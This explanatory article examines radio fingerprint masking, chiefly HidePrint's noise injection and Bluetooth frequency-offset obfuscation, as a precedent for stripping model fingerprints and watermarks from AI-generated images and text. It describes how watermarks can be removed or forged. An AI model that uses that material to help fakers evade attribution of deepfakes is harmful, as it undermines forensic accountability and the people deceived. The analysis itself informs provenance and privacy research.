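# Radio fingerprint masking as a precedent for removing model attribution from AI outputs

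## Attribution signatures in radio signals and AI outputs

Radio fingerprint masking means deliberately altering a radio signal so that a receiver can no longer identify the device that sent it. Every transmitter has small manufacturing flaws that leave a stable trace in its signal, and software can learn to recognise the device by that trace, even when the device keeps changing its address. Oligeri and Sciancalepore (2024) reported in *HidePrint* that a transmitter can defeat such recognition by adding a little random noise to its own signal, lowering signal quality by only 0.1 decibels. The version they presented at the security conference AsiaCCS in June 2026 (Oligeri and Sciancalepore, 2026) gives the same figure.

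Texts and images from generative AI models also carry traces of their origin. Some are accidental, like the radio's, and the model's provider adds others on purpose. The radio result suggests that a little masking might hide which model made a text or an image while leaving it as useful as before. If so, a faker could remove the traces that an investigator uses to name the source of a fake photograph, with almost no loss of quality. The claim would be wrong if the source stayed recognisable, perhaps only to somebody who expects the masking, or if the masking spoiled the output.

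### Fingerprints and watermarks

In this field, a *fingerprint* is an unintended, stable pattern in a signal or output that identifies the device or model that made it. In a phone, one such pattern comes from the crystal that sets the transmitting frequency. No crystal vibrates at exactly its nominal rate, so each phone transmits slightly off frequency. In 2022, Givehchian, Bhaskar and colleagues used this offset and other transmitter flaws to recognise Bluetooth devices in coffee shops and other public places (*Evaluating Physical-Layer BLE Location Tracking Attacks on Mobile Devices*).

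Image generators leave statistical regularities in the pixels or frequency spectrum of their images. Yao and Juarez, in *SPRINT*, call such traces passive because a third party can use them without changing the generator or needing the provider's help. In text, the pattern lies largely in word choice, which *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) describes as an implicit fingerprint. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on answers from five chat models of 2024, including ChatGPT and Claude. The classifier identified the right model for 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for guessing, without relying on any deliberate mark.

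A *watermark* is a pattern that someone deliberately puts into an output so that a detector can later find it. Satellite navigation signals can carry watermarks. Each satellite repeats a known sequence of plus and minus ones, the spreading code, which a receiver matches to measure its distance from the satellite. *Authentication Security of Combinatorial Watermarking for GNSS Signal Authentication* (2024) analyses a scheme in which the provider secretly flips a few sections of this sequence, 52 out of 1,023 in one design. The receiver stores the raw signal, waits for the provider to publish the secret, and then checks whether the recording fits the flipped sequence better than the ordinary one. In Chimera, a design of this kind for GPS, the provider changes the secret every three minutes and publishes each one only after replacing it (Scott, 2019).

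*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel et al., 2025) describes how Google marks the images its own models generate. One neural network alters the finished image imperceptibly, and another, the decoder, checks for the alteration. By the time of the paper, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way. Text has no pixels to alter, so a provider has to mark the wording itself by steering the model's random choices among possible next words. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) explains that such a mark is weaker in text that leaves the model little choice, such as computer code, than in a story.

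People use these words more loosely in public debate. Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Watermarking* that "AI watermarking" often also covers metadata tags and after-the-fact detectors. "Fingerprinting" can also mean a database of compact descriptions of the pictures a service has generated, which is how Gowal and colleagues use it.

The watermark in the satellite example is evidence that a signal is genuine, whereas an AI watermark is evidence that content is synthetic. Susser and colleagues therefore conclude that a traditional watermark should be hard to forge and an AI watermark hard to remove. Leaving the watermark out of a false GPS signal does not help the person broadcasting it, since a receiver that checks for the watermark will not accept the signal as genuine. But a generated photograph is much easier to pass off as real without a watermark, since most real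 photographs do not carry one either.

### Naming, hiding and faking a source

*Attribution* means identifying the particular transmitter or model behind an output. Detection only separates AI-generated content from other content, and Gowal and colleagues point out that even a reliable detector would usually leave the exact origin unknown. The *verifier* is whoever tries to identify the source, such as a forensic analyst with a suspect picture, a platform running a watermark detector, or a stalker with a radio receiver.

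A verifier can run a closed test or an open one. In a closed test, as Yao and Juarez describe it, the verifier knows all the candidates and picks the one that fits best. In an open test, the verifier accepts or rejects a single claimed source. Oligeri and Sciancalepore gave their eavesdropper both kinds of test. It had to choose among ten known radios, where a random guess is right one time in ten, and to spot one target radio among others. A closed test always names a candidate on the list, so it attributes an image that has lost its fingerprint to a model that did not produce it, instead of reporting the source as unknown.

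*Masking* changes a signal or output so that the verifier no longer recognises its fingerprint or watermark. Successful masking results in *removal*, which means the true source is unrecognisable. Added noise can mask a radio signal, and rewording can mask a text. For images, the University of Edinburgh reported in March 2026 that ordinary compression, resizing or blurring is sometimes enough to obscure a fingerprint. *Forgery* makes a signal or output point to a chosen wrong source. A hostile transmitter can imitate a satellite, and the Edinburgh researchers altered pictures so that they appeared to come from a different company's model. For text, *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) warns that an imitated watermark can damage a provider's reputation, and can incriminate a customer if the watermark carries that customer's identity.

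A *keyed scheme* depends on a secret, so outsiders cannot reproduce the verifier's test. Chimera is keyed until the provider publishes each secret, and a text watermark is keyed if only the provider knows the rule that steers the word choices. A passive fingerprint can also be keyed. In SPRINT, the verifier secretly picks 32 of the 196,608 colour values in a small picture and trains a network on one generator's pictures to predict those values from the whole image. A low prediction error then points to that generator. Somebody who knows the method but not the positions has to guess what to disturb. Ordinary radio fingerprinting has no such secret, and friendly and hostile receivers learn from the same signal, so noise that stops one from identifying the transmitter tends to stop the other too.

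### Signal quality and error rates

Radio engineers express the quality of a link as its *signal-to-noise ratio* (SNR), signal power divided by noise power, and usually give it in decibels (dB):

SNR in dB = 10 × log₁₀(signal power ÷ noise power)

A signal with 100 times the power of the noise has an SNR of 20 dB, and one with 10 times the power has 10 dB. Losing 3 dB roughly halves the ratio. Losing 0.1 dB takes it from 100 to about 97.7, as if the noise had grown by 2.3% (own calculation). The satellite watermark with 52 flipped sections causes a larger loss, about 0.9 dB for a receiver that ignores it (own calculation). Images and text have no equally simple measure of usefulness. Gowal and colleagues found the common automatic measures of picture quality unreliable and relied mainly on human raters.

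Any attribution test also needs a *false-positive rate*, the share of outputs not from a source, or not watermarked, that the test wrongly flags. The test gives each output a score, and the verifier decides how high a score counts as a match, usually by running the test on many unmarked outputs and setting a threshold that only a tolerable share of them exceed. Gowal and colleagues count the unmarked pictures that score at least as high as the new one, add one, and divide by the total number of unmarked pictures plus one. This gives a p-value, the probability of a score at least that high if the new picture has no watermark. With 9,999 unmarked pictures and a limit of 0.1%, the rate at which they compare watermarks, a new picture counts as marked only if at most nine of the unmarked ones score at least as high (own calculation). The guarantee holds only while new pictures resemble those in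 the calibration set, and a stricter limit makes the test miss more marks.

The acceptable false-positive rate depends on the use. According to Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints*, even 1% is unlikely to be good enough for spam detection or education. Suppose that 1,000 out of 100,000 pictures come from a certain model, and that a test catches 950 of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test also flags 990 of the other 99,000 pictures, so more than half of the flagged pictures come from somewhere else. At 0.1%, it flags only 99 of those, and about nine in ten flagged pictures are the model's (own calculation).

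A verifier who has samples only from the target source cannot set the false-positive rate in advance. To recognise a single radio, Oligeri and Sciancalepore measure a trained network's error in reconstructing that radio's signals, and set the threshold at the mean error plus 3.5 standard deviations. Yao and Juarez use a percentile of the scores of genuine images. Both rules control how often the test rejects the true source. How often it accepts other sources depends on how closely they resemble the target, and can only be measured by running the test on them.

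Givehchian and colleagues tested 162 Bluetooth devices, taking each in turn as the target and counting how many others their classifier mistook for it. The median false-positive rate was 0.62%, or one wrong device (own calculation). For 40% of the devices, the rate was zero, while for a few it reached 10%. An average for the whole method would hide this spread, and a person accused because of a match needs to know the rate for that particular target.

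### Who wants signatures kept, and who wants them gone

Forensic analysts want signatures because metadata are easy to delete and often missing, so a pattern in the pixels may be the only clue to the tool behind a deepfake. But they also have reason to distrust that clue. Marc Juarez, a co-author of the Edinburgh study, told the University of Edinburgh that "any accountability tool will itself become a target for attack". Auditors have a narrower use for signatures, which is to check whether a provider has had one version of a model certified and then quietly served a cheaper one. Yao and Juarez designed part of their test to catch that substitution from the outputs alone.

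Regulators want marks as well, and the EU's AI Act requires providers to add them. American legislatures have been slower. Of the 43 bills and laws that Fábrega and colleagues collected for 2022 to early 2025, only seven had passed. Model providers are divided. A mark helps a company show which content is its own and disown what is not, but it may also put customers off. Fábrega and colleagues cite reports that in 2024 OpenAI left watermarks out of ChatGPT's text partly because it feared people would use the product less.

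Watermarks can remain useful for some purposes even when many are removed. Susser and colleagues propose using them to estimate how much synthetic material is entering a music service or a preprint archive, much as epidemiologists test wastewater instead of individual patients. If a tenth of users remove the watermark, the estimate will be somewhat low, but a prosecutor who needs to attribute a single exhibit has no watermark evidence if its mark has been removed.

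People often have good reasons to want signatures removed, most clearly when others track them through their devices. Phones and watches send hundreds of short Bluetooth messages a minute and change their addresses about every 15 minutes to prevent tracking, but a radio fingerprint gets around that protection. Givehchian and colleagues found that 47% of a sample of 647 devices were unique on two measured flaws alone. Nishant Bhaskar, a co-author, told UC San Diego that, as far as the team knew, only switching the phone off was certain to stop the messages. But the fingerprint reveals only that a device is present, and nothing else about its owner, and the team concluded that an attacker's ability to follow a particular person depends largely on luck.

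The same physical trait can protect people from stalkers. In *AirCatch*, Mishra, Noubir and colleagues (2026) built a receiver for about ten dollars that detects a hidden tracking tag by its frequency offset, even when the stalker has modified the tag to change its identifier with every transmission. They acknowledge that a tag that also disguised its frequency offset might escape detection, so masking technology for phones would also be useful to stalkers.

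Writers also object that a public "AI-generated" label doesn't show who contributed what to work that a person and a model wrote together. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) opposes turning invisible watermarks into such labels for this reason. A mark can also carry more than the name of a model. The version of SynthID that Google offers to partners holds 136 bits in a picture, far more than needed to give every user on earth a unique number, and a writer on a sensitive subject may reasonably not want a customer number in the text. Metadata raise a similar concern, and the World Privacy Forum's *WPF advises NIST regarding synthetic content and data governance* asks the US standards agency to attend to the "digital exhaust" that they can contain.

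People who make fraudulent voice messages or fake intimate pictures have the strongest motive to remove the trace. No technical test distinguishes them from the anxious writer, because both make the same change to the same kind of file. Both are therefore burdened by a rule that forbids removal and helped by a tool that makes it easy.

### Who does the masking

The radio case and the watermark case differ in who acts. A phone owner who masks the phone's signal is hiding an accidental trait of their own device. Nobody chose the error in the crystal or designed it to survive noise. The owner also controls the transmitter and can add noise before the signal leaves it.

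The provider adds a watermark, and the user or a later holder of the file tries to remove it. That person works on a finished output and usually does not know what the pattern looks like. The provider has prepared for such attempts. Gowal and colleagues trained their system to withstand a wide range of image changes, and they can keep improving the decoder after the marked pictures are in circulation, although they can no longer change the mark in those pictures. Natural fingerprints of AI models are more like the crystal's error, because nobody designed them to last. But the user normally does the masking there too and, unlike the phone's owner, seldom controls the machine that leaves the trace.

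## How a receiver recognises a radio by its hardware

A transmitter turns bits into a radio wave in a few analogue stages, and each stage adds its own small error to the fingerprint. *Physical Layer-Based Device Fingerprinting For Wireless Security* (Zhang, Ardizzon and colleagues, 2025) surveys the field and describes the errors stage by stage. The easiest signal to follow through the stages is *binary phase-shift keying* (BPSK), which represents each bit as one of two phases of the wave. Some Wi-Fi, Zigbee and satellite links use BPSK, as did Oligeri and Sciancalepore in their masking experiments.

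### From bits to the air

A radio wave at frequency f₀ has a strength and a phase, which is its position within the cycle. Two numbers, I and Q, describe both:

signal(t) = I × cos(2πf₀t) − Q × sin(2πf₀t)

I is the in-phase part of the wave, and Q is the quadrature part, which is a quarter of a cycle away from it. A pair of I and Q values is called an *IQ sample*. On a chart with I on the horizontal axis and Q on the vertical, each sample is a point. Its distance from the centre gives the strength of the wave, and its angle gives the phase.

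BPSK uses only two points. The transmitter sends I = 1 and Q = 0 for a 1, and I = −1 and Q = 0 for a 0, which turns the wave upside down. With perfect hardware and no noise, every received sample would land on one of these points, but real samples form two small clouds around them. In *The Day-After-Tomorrow*, AlHazbi, Sciancalepore and Oligeri (2023) connected a transmitter to a receiver by cable, so that almost nothing could disturb the signal on the way. The clouds still had a shape specific to that pair of radios.

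Oligeri and Sciancalepore write the strength of a received point as 1 + ε₁ and its phase as 0° + ε₂ or 180° + ε₂, depending on the bit. The fingerprint is the pair of small errors, ε₁ and ε₂, by which the points consistently miss their targets.

### Where each flaw enters

The *oscillator* generates the wave, but it runs slightly fast or slow, by an amount Δf. The received points therefore rotate around the centre of the chart, and after t seconds they have turned by

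rotation = 360° × Δf × t

If an oscillator meant for 900 MHz is off by one part in a million, Δf is 900 Hz. At 250,000 bits a second, the points then turn by 1.3° from one bit to the next and complete a circle every 278 bits (own calculation). The receiver's oscillator is also slightly off, so the receiver measures only the difference between the two. Wi-Fi makes this measurement easy because every frame begins with a short known sequence, repeated several times. *SMoRFFI* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compares each sample with the one 16 places later, where the sequence repeats, and divides the average change of angle by 16.

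The oscillator also jitters. This *phase noise* adds a random angle φ(t) to the steady rotation:

rotation = 360° × Δf × t + φ(t)

It smears each cloud along an arc. Nobody can predict a single jitter, but its typical size depends on the oscillator.

Next, the *mixer* puts I and Q onto the wave in two separate branches. If one branch amplifies a little more than the other, or if the two are not exactly a quarter of a cycle apart, the signal has an *I/Q imbalance*. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning based Cross-Receiver Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification Under Varying Channels*, write the distorted point as a complex number:

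z = g₁ × I × e^(jθ/2) + j × g₂ × Q × e^(−jθ/2)

Here g₁ and g₂ are the gains of the two branches, θ is the error in the angle between them, and j marks the vertical direction on the chart. In BPSK, Q is zero and only the first term remains. With a gain mismatch of 1 dB and an angle error of 2°, the points move from ±1 to ±1.06 and rotate by 1° (own calculation). Both points change by the same amount, so a BPSK receiver that corrects the overall strength and angle removes most of the flaw's effect. More of the effect remains in modulations that also use Q.

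The mixer may also let a little of the unmodulated wave leak through. *Characterizing and Mitigating the Effects of Device Temperature on RF Fingerprinting Accuracy* (Albousayri and Hamdaoui, 2026) lists this as a separate flaw, the DC offset. It adds the same constant to every sample, so the two points might sit at 1.01 and −0.99 and no longer be symmetric about zero.

The *power amplifier* comes last, and it amplifies strong inputs proportionally less than weak ones. He and colleagues simulate this with the Saleh model, in which an input of strength r comes out with strength

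A(r) = α₁r ÷ (1 + β₁r²)

With α₁ = 1 and β₁ = 0.05, an input of 0.5 comes out as 0.494, but an input of 1 as only 0.952 (own calculation). A second formula, P(r) = α₂r² ÷ (1 + β₂r²), gives the phase shift, which also depends on the input's strength. BPSK's two points are equally strong, but the transmitter smooths the transitions between them, so the signal's strength at any moment depends partly on the neighbouring bits. The amplifier distorts the signal more when it is stronger, which gives each cloud a characteristic shape.

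The signal then travels to the receiver, which has a mixer and an oscillator with flaws of their own. Zhang and colleagues sum up the whole journey as

y = R(h ∗ F(x)) + n

where x is the ideal signal, F the transmitter's flaws, h the path through the air, R the receiver's flaws and n noise. The star means that the path adds delayed and weakened copies of the signal to one another, because the wave also bounces off walls and people. Only F identifies the transmitter, but the receiver records the combined result.

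### What the demodulator discards

The demodulator reads a sample as 1 if I is positive and as 0 if I is negative, so samples at (0.97, 0.03) and (1.04, −0.02) both become 1. The first sample is slightly weak and the second slightly strong. The fingerprint consists of such differences, and they can't be recovered from the bits. A flaw would change a bit only if it were large enough to flip the sign of I.

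Receivers remove some of the pattern even earlier, because they correct for hardware flaws to keep the link reliable. The receiver that Oligeri and Sciancalepore built has automatic gain control, which evens out the signal strength, and a Costas loop, a standard component that removes the frequency offset by tracking the rotating points and holding them still. Their results therefore cover only the finer pattern left in the clouds, not recognition by frequency offset, which Givehchian and colleagues used on Bluetooth devices.

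Fingerprinting a radio requires access to the samples before the demodulator converts them to bits. Researchers mostly use a *software-defined radio*, which passes raw samples to a computer. The fingerprint is *task-irrelevant variation*, meaning that changing it does not affect what the link's user needs from the signal. Masking depends on the transmitter being able to shift the samples without changing any bits, which it can do as long as they stay well on their own side of the centre.

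### Two ways to learn the pattern

One method feeds the samples directly into a neural network. Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026), in *Dataset and Experimental Testbed for Deep Learning-Based Bluetooth Device Fingerprinting*, use 512 samples from each Bluetooth message, about 85 microseconds of signal (own calculation). They train the network on many labelled messages from each device. For a new message, the network computes a probability for each known device and outputs the most probable one. Because a network might learn to identify devices by their addresses instead of their hardware flaws, they give all 31 devices the same address.

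Training a network on raw radio samples works with any kind of radio signal, and the designer doesn't need to know which hardware flaws matter. But the samples also contain noise and echoes from the room where they were recorded, and the network may learn those as well.

The other method turns the cloud into a picture. Oligeri and Sciancalepore collect 100,000 BPSK samples, mirror the left cloud onto the right one and cut off about 2,000 outliers. They lay a grid of 224 by 224 tiles over the cloud and use the number of samples in each tile as the brightness of one pixel. With a new last layer and some retraining, ResNet-18, an image-recognition network already trained on ordinary photographs, can tell the pictures of ten radios apart.

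Noise scatters samples in all directions, but over 100,000 of them it mostly blurs the picture evenly, while a hardware flaw distorts the picture the same way every time. The histogram is a form of *pooling*, or combining evidence from many samples before deciding. It needs far more signal than the first method. At 250,000 bits a second, one picture requires 0.4 seconds of transmission, or 12.5 kilobytes of data (own calculation). A sensor that sends one short reading an hour would take a long time to send that much.

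### How accurate recognition is

Researchers also use other inputs. Guo and colleagues calculate the frequency offset, the I/Q gain imbalance and several other features, then use a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, to identify the radio. *Towards Channel-Robust and Receiver-Independent Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a spectrogram, which shows how the signal's frequencies change over time, to identify devices that use LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio technology for sensors.

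| Source | Devices | Method and conditions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albousayri and Hamdaoui | 31 Bluetooth boards of one model | Raw IQ, 1 m outdoors, same position as in training | 99.7% |
| Oligeri and Sciancalepore | 10 software-defined radios of one model | Histogram, a few metres apart in a busy office, no added noise | 96% |
| Ma and colleagues | 10 LoRa devices | Spectrogram, new positions and moving devices, same receiver | Above 91% |
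| Guo and colleagues | 123 Wi-Fi boards of one model | Calculated features, always 50 cm from the receiver | 89% |
| Zhang and colleagues (survey) | 66 Iridium satellites | Images made from IQ samples received on the ground | Above 80% |
| Zhang and colleagues (survey) | 18 Bluetooth devices | SNR above 10 dB | Above 75% |
| Zhang and colleagues (survey) | LoRa devices | Distances of up to 100 m | 59–99% |

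The figures cannot be ranked against each other because the tasks differ too much. Devices of one model are harder to tell apart than a mixture of brands, and with 123 candidates a random guess is right less than once in a hundred tries. The figures also come mostly from closed tests.

Some of the test conditions make the verifier's task easier. Oligeri and Sciancalepore's wireless data contain one noise-free, five-minute recording per radio, so the training and test pictures behind the 96% came from the same recording. Zhang and colleagues recommend always collecting training and test data on different days. Feng and Sehatbakhsh (2025), in *To See or Not to See*, found that most experiments involve tens or hundreds of devices, although a few with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or RFID tags reached thousands. The distances are usually short too. LoRa can carry a signal for kilometres, but one LoRa system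 in their survey was tested in a room of 2,240 square feet. A stalker in a city would have to pick out one phone among many unknown ones, from farther away.

### What upsets recognition

Even without masking, a radio's fingerprint shifts in ordinary use, and heat is one cause. Albousayri and Hamdaoui recorded 12 Bluetooth devices for 20 minutes after switching them on. The devices warmed from about 30°C to 56°C, mostly in the first five minutes. A network trained on the first three minutes later recognised only about 40% of messages. When the researchers first removed the frequency offset from the samples, accuracy stayed at about 90%, so the oscillator caused most of the loss in accuracy. A network that also received the device's temperature stayed above 97% accuracy, and reached about 92% when the researchers blocked the direct path with a piece of metal. But the devices measured their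 own temperature and included it in their messages, which a person trying to avoid tracking would not let them do.

The frequency offset is still of some use to a patient tracker. Zhang and colleagues describe a study of LoRa devices in which the offset changed quickly after switching on, but its average remained fairly stable over the seven months of the study.

Restarting a radio can reduce recognition accuracy as much as heating it. AlHazbi and colleagues connected six transmitters to a receiver by cable, one at a time, to rule out changes in the wireless channel. When they recorded each radio for three days without a break, a raw-IQ network misclassified only about 1% of the samples. When they switched both transmitter and receiver off and on between recordings, average accuracy fell to between 30% and 60%, and training on more recordings did not help. With five recordings to train on,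 histograms gave more than 90% accuracy, compared with about 35% for raw samples. In a house, with wireless recordings over four days and restarts between them, histograms reached about 85% and raw samples about 45%.

AlHazbi and colleagues suspect that restarting a software-defined radio resets internal parameters. They used only one radio model and always restarted the transmitter and receiver together, so the experiment does not show that a phone gets a new fingerprint when its owner restarts it. In a test of masking, if the radios restart between the unmasked and masked recordings, some of the lost accuracy may come from the restart rather than the mask.

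The path through the air, which engineers call the *channel*, changes whenever something moves. AlHazbi and colleagues saw the clouds change shape completely while a person walked past. They also cite an earlier experiment in which accuracy dropped from 85% to 9% when training and test data came from different environments. The loss was milder for the 31 Bluetooth boards. After training at 1 m, raw-IQ networks recognised about 82% of messages at 1.5 m, about 96% at 2 m and 73–78% at 3 m. Distance alone cannot explain why accuracy was lower at 1.5 m than at 2 m, and different reflections at each position probably played a part. A method based on how fast the signal's phase changes stayed above 90% at all three distances.

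Ma and colleagues chose the spectrogram because it makes the channel easier to separate from the hardware. When there is little noise, the contributions of transmitter, channel and receiver add together on a logarithmic scale. They also added simulated echoes to the training data, which helped keep accuracy at 91% in their hardest channel test, where a person carried the devices around at 2 metres a second. Using raw samples instead of spectrograms always gave lower accuracy in these tests.

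A different receiver also changes the recorded fingerprint, because its own flaws are part of every sample. Zhang and colleagues report a simulation in which accuracy fell by up to 20% when the receiver's I/Q imbalance changed after training. A second network, trained by He and colleagues, translates between two receivers. Its accuracy was above 90% for 12 simulated Wi-Fi transmitters, but this was at an SNR of 24 dB, and many real systems work below 20 dB. Ma and colleagues recorded the same devices with two receivers and trained the network to find what the recordings had in common. With six receivers, some of them cheap, and a person walking about with the device, accuracy stayed above 85% for ten devices. An eavesdropper may not need many recordings. When the team first trained a network on public recordings of other LoRa devices, 20 messages from each new device were enough for 77% accuracy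 in one test, compared with 26% without that earlier training.

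## How injected noise hides a radio and what it costs the link

Oligeri and Sciancalepore developed HidePrint to deliberately disturb a radio's fingerprint, which heat, restarts and reflections already disturb by accident. The transmitter adds a small random error to every sample before sending it, so both the intended receiver and the eavesdropper get the noisy signal. The errors are too small to change the bits, but they disturb the fine shape of the clouds that the eavesdropper relies on.

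### The noise and the recordings

HidePrint adds a random term to each of the two small errors, ε₁ and ε₂, that make up the fingerprint of a BPSK signal:

strength = 1 + ε₁ + n₁

phase = 0° + ε₂ + n₂, or 180° + ε₂ + n₂

The transmitter draws new values of n₁ and n₂ for every sample. The hardware errors stay in the signal, but the random terms scatter the samples and blur the clouds. For values this small, the effect is practically the same as adding one random number to I and another to Q. The noise doesn't depend on the transmitter's fingerprint, so the same noise works for any radio.

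Oligeri and Sciancalepore give the noise level as a standard deviation, σ, relative to a signal of strength 1. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.02, about two-thirds of the random values lie between −0.02 and 0.02. To flip a bit on a BPSK link, the noise would have to push a sample across the centre, 50 standard deviations away (own calculation). The added noise therefore causes no bit errors by itself, but it can make errors from the existing noise slightly more likely.

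The researchers first connected their ten radios to the receiver by cable, which excluded reflections and isolated the effect of the noise. They then used antennas in the busy office. An attenuator weakened the signal on both links by 30 dB, or a thousandfold, to imitate a longer distance.

Each radio transmitted for five minutes at each of six noise levels, from 0 to 0.05 in steps of 0.01. The researchers tested four types of noise by cable, which gave 240 recordings, and only Gaussian noise over the air, which gave 60. Five minutes at 250,000 samples a second gives 75 million samples, enough for 750 histogram pictures (own calculation; the paper's figure of 750 million does not fit the sample rate).

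The four types of noise differ mainly in how often they produce extreme values. Uniform noise never exceeds a fixed limit. Gaussian noise rarely goes beyond three standard deviations, and Laplacian noise does so more often. Impulse noise consists mostly of isolated spikes.

### Results against a verifier trained on clean signals

In the closed test, the verifier trained ResNet-18 on noise-free pictures of all ten radios, then used it to identify the radio behind each noisy picture. For signals sent by cable, the network was right about 25% of the time at σ = 0.01 and 10% of the time at σ = 0.02, which is no better than guessing. All four types of noise had the same effect. In a two-dimensional plot of the network's outputs, the clean pictures formed ten separate groups, one for each radio, but at σ = 0.02 the groups overlapped.

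Over the air, accuracy was 96% without noise, 56% at σ = 0.01 and 16% at 0.02. Accuracy at 0.01 was higher than by cable, which Oligeri and Sciancalepore attribute to the channel. All ten radios shared one path to the receiver by cable, but over the air each had a slightly different path, which the network had partly learned. The 56% would therefore probably fall if the radios swapped places.

The researchers also trained a version of ResNet-18 on raw IQ samples, 10,000 at a time. It recognised clean signals about as well as the histogram method, but its accuracy had already fallen to 10% at σ = 0.01. A histogram pools ten times as many samples, which averages out more of the noise.

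For the open test, the researchers trained a separate *autoencoder* for each radio on clean cable recordings. An autoencoder compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it, and a large error suggests that the picture came from another radio. Each autoencoder accepted all the clean pictures from its own radio, and all but two rejected everything else. Those two, whose radios had similar fingerprints, accepted about 1% of the other pictures.

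The rejected pictures included the target radio's own masked signals, so a masked radio looked like an unknown device. This is a complete failure for somebody searching for one particular phone, but at least the test doesn't misidentify it as another device, as a closed test would.

In the conference version of June 2026, Oligeri and Sciancalepore again state that noise of at least 0.02 prevents fingerprinting "in all the considered scenarios". This slightly overstates the result. Even a verifier trained on clean signals scored 16% over the air, which is above chance, and a network also trained on noisy signals did much better.

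### The cost in signal quality

The cost of the noise depends on how clean the link was before. Let the signal power be 1 and the existing noise power 1/S, so that S is the SNR as a plain ratio. Noise with standard deviation s in I, and the same again in Q, adds 2s² to the noise power. The SNR then falls from S to

S ÷ (1 + 2s²S)

and the loss in decibels is

loss = 10 × log₁₀(1 + 2s²S)

The table gives the loss for three noise levels (own calculation).

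| SNR before masking | s = 0.01 | s = 0.02 | s = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 dB | 0.01 dB | 0.03 dB | 0.21 dB |
| 15 dB | 0.03 dB | 0.11 dB | 0.64 dB |
| 20 dB | 0.09 dB | 0.33 dB | 1.76 dB |
| 25 dB | 0.27 dB | 0.98 dB | 4.12 dB |
| 30 dB | 0.79 dB | 2.55 dB | 7.78 dB |

The published loss of 0.1 dB therefore corresponds to a link with an SNR of about 15 dB. A noisier link loses even less, because the added noise is small compared with the noise already present. On a very clean link, the added noise becomes the main source of noise. At s = 0.02 the signal has 1,250 times the power of the added noise, so no masked link can have an SNR above 31 dB, however good the equipment (own calculation). These figures take σ as the standard deviation in each of I and Q. If σ covers both together, the added noise has half the power, and a loss of 0.1 dB corresponds to a link at about 18 dB.

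Such losses hardly matter for a simple BPSK link. At an SNR of 10 dB, an ideal receiver gets about 3.9 bits in a million wrong without the mask and about 4.2 with it (own calculation). A sensor that occasionally sends a short reading would not need to resend noticeably more messages.

Oligeri and Sciancalepore tested only BPSK, but they expect faster modulations to withstand a loss of 0.1 dB too. One of these is 64-QAM, which Wi-Fi uses on good links. It has 64 points to BPSK's two, so it sends six bits at a time. At the same average power, each point is only 0.15 from the nearest boundary, or about eight standard deviations at s = 0.02 and three at s = 0.05 (own calculation). 64-QAM would probably withstand a loss of 0.1 dB, but it needs a clean link, where the same noise causes a larger loss. At an SNR of 25 dB the loss is about 1 dB, which could force a connection with little margin to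 switch to a slower modulation.

### How much of the effect comes from the noise

The small loss in SNR also raises a doubt about the recognition results. A 0.1 dB drop in SNR means the clouds are only about 1.2% wider. At σ = 0.01, they widened by about 0.3% (own calculation), yet accuracy over the air fell from 96% to 56%. A network that fails after such a slight change must rely on very fine detail, so a small change in reception would probably reduce its accuracy too.

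Restarts or other differences between the recordings may explain part of the drop, because only the clean test pictures came from the same recordings as the training pictures. A second clean recording of each radio, made under the same conditions as the noisy ones, would have shown how much of the drop the noise caused. The noise does contribute, because accuracy fell further when σ rose from 0.01 to 0.02, and the network had not trained on recordings made at either level.

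The test was also small, with ten radios on a fixed link of a few metres. Oligeri and Sciancalepore argue that recognition is most reliable under these conditions, so the mask should work at least as well under harder ones. That is plausible for a phone moving through a crowd, where a network trained on clean signals would be less reliable anyway, but less certain when verifiers train on more varied signals, as Ma and colleagues did using simulated echoes.

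### Changing the carrier frequency

HidePrint hardly affects the frequency offset, the easiest flaw to measure. Noise of 0.02 shifts the phase of a sample by about 1°. If the added noise is the only source of error, an eavesdropper who compares two samples a ten-thousandth of a second apart can still measure the offset to within about 45 Hz (own calculation). The offsets of Bluetooth devices differ by thousands of hertz. The experiments didn't reveal this weakness because the receiver's Costas loop had already removed the offset, a step an eavesdropper would leave out.

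After showing that Bluetooth devices can be used to track their owners, the San Diego team looked for a way to disguise the devices. *Practical Obfuscation of BLE Physical-Layer Fingerprints on Mobile Devices* (Givehchian, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that keeps changing the signal's frequency offset and leaves the rest of the signal alone. The Bluetooth standard allows an error of 150 kHz in either direction. In a sample of 1,000 devices from coffee shops, libraries and food courts, the offsets had a standard deviation of only 9.12 kHz, so a device can vary its offset widely and stay within the standard.

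If the device drew a new offset for every packet, an eavesdropper could average many packets and recover the device's true offset. Givehchian and colleagues therefore have the device change its offset only when it changes its address, about every 15 minutes. But an eavesdropper who watches continuously can often link the old address to the new one, because one disappears just as the other appears, and can then average over several addresses. To slow this down, every eight hours the device also moves the centre of the range from which it draws its offsets, so that the average settles on a wrong value for most of a working day.

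Givehchian and colleagues tested the method against an unusually well-informed attacker, who knew the masking method, all its settings and the target's true offset. They used recordings of 1,443 devices from a public building, masked a fifth of them, and chose targets with rare offsets, which are the hardest to hide. The attacker identified unmasked targets almost perfectly after one minute, but with masking was right only 60–70% of the time after 24 hours of continuous observation, when guessing would give 50%. To match the one-minute accuracy, the attacker would have to watch a stationary masked target for more than ten days.

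Shifting the transmitter's frequency has almost no effect on the link. A Pixel phone received about as many packets when the transmitter was off by as much as 300 kHz, three times the largest shift Givehchian and colleagues used. Changing the offset also takes little extra energy, because a Bluetooth chip already retunes when it switches channels. An earlier team had built a special circuit to do this and tested it against 20 Bluetooth chips in a laboratory. Givehchian and colleagues only had to change the firmware of an ordinary chip, although not all manufacturers publish the necessary commands.

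HidePrint needs deeper access to the radio because it adds noise during sample processing. Givehchian and colleagues could not alter this processing in commercial wireless chips because it is proprietary and closed to users. A phone owner would therefore depend on the chip's manufacturer to add the noise.

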